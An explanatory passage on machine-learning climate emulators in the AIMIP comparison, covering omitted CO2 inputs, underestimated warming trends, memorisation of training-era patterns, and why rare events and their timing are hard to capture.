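An invariant measure describes a system whose rules stay the same. Rising greenhouse gases change the rules of the climate, so past frequencies are only a partial guide to future ones. AIMIP left carbon dioxide out of the models' inputs. Its concentration rises so steadily that a network can work out the date from it and memorise when events such as large El Niños occurred. The models had to infer the effects of warming from sea surface temperatures instead.

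Most of them underestimated the warming trends at least slightly, even in the years they had trained on. NeuralGCM, the two ArchesWeather models and DLESyM captured the strong warming of 2015–2024 better than ACE2.1-ERA5, cBottle and a model with monthly steps, though DLESyM's training data included the first year and a half of that decade. When Henn and colleagues raised sea surface temperatures by 2 and 4 °C, the models' predictions diverged from one another. No observations exist for such a climate, so only physics-based models can indicate which predictions are plausible.

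A model can also produce a correct trend for the wrong reason. *Benchmarking AIMIP models over the satellite era* (2026) found that most of the emulators cooled the stratosphere although nothing in their inputs should cause this. Some shifted the jet stream without the temperature changes that normally accompany such a shift. One reproduced a regular cycle of stratospheric winds only during its training years, which suggests it had memorised the cycle.

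Rare events are difficult because the training data contain few or no examples of them. An event that occurs once a century on average has only a 30% chance of appearing in 36 years of data. An emulator can simulate thousands of years with little compute, which reduces the sampling error in its estimate of how often the event occurs but doesn't correct errors it learned in training. Matching distributions during training helps little, because a state that occurs 0.1% of the time appears in only 12% of batches of 128 samples.

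Even perfect statistics show only how often an event occurs, not when. The AIMIP simulations can place some effects of El Niño in the correct year, but only because they use observed sea surface temperatures, which reflect when each El Niño happened. To do the same for a future year, someone would first have to predict those temperatures.
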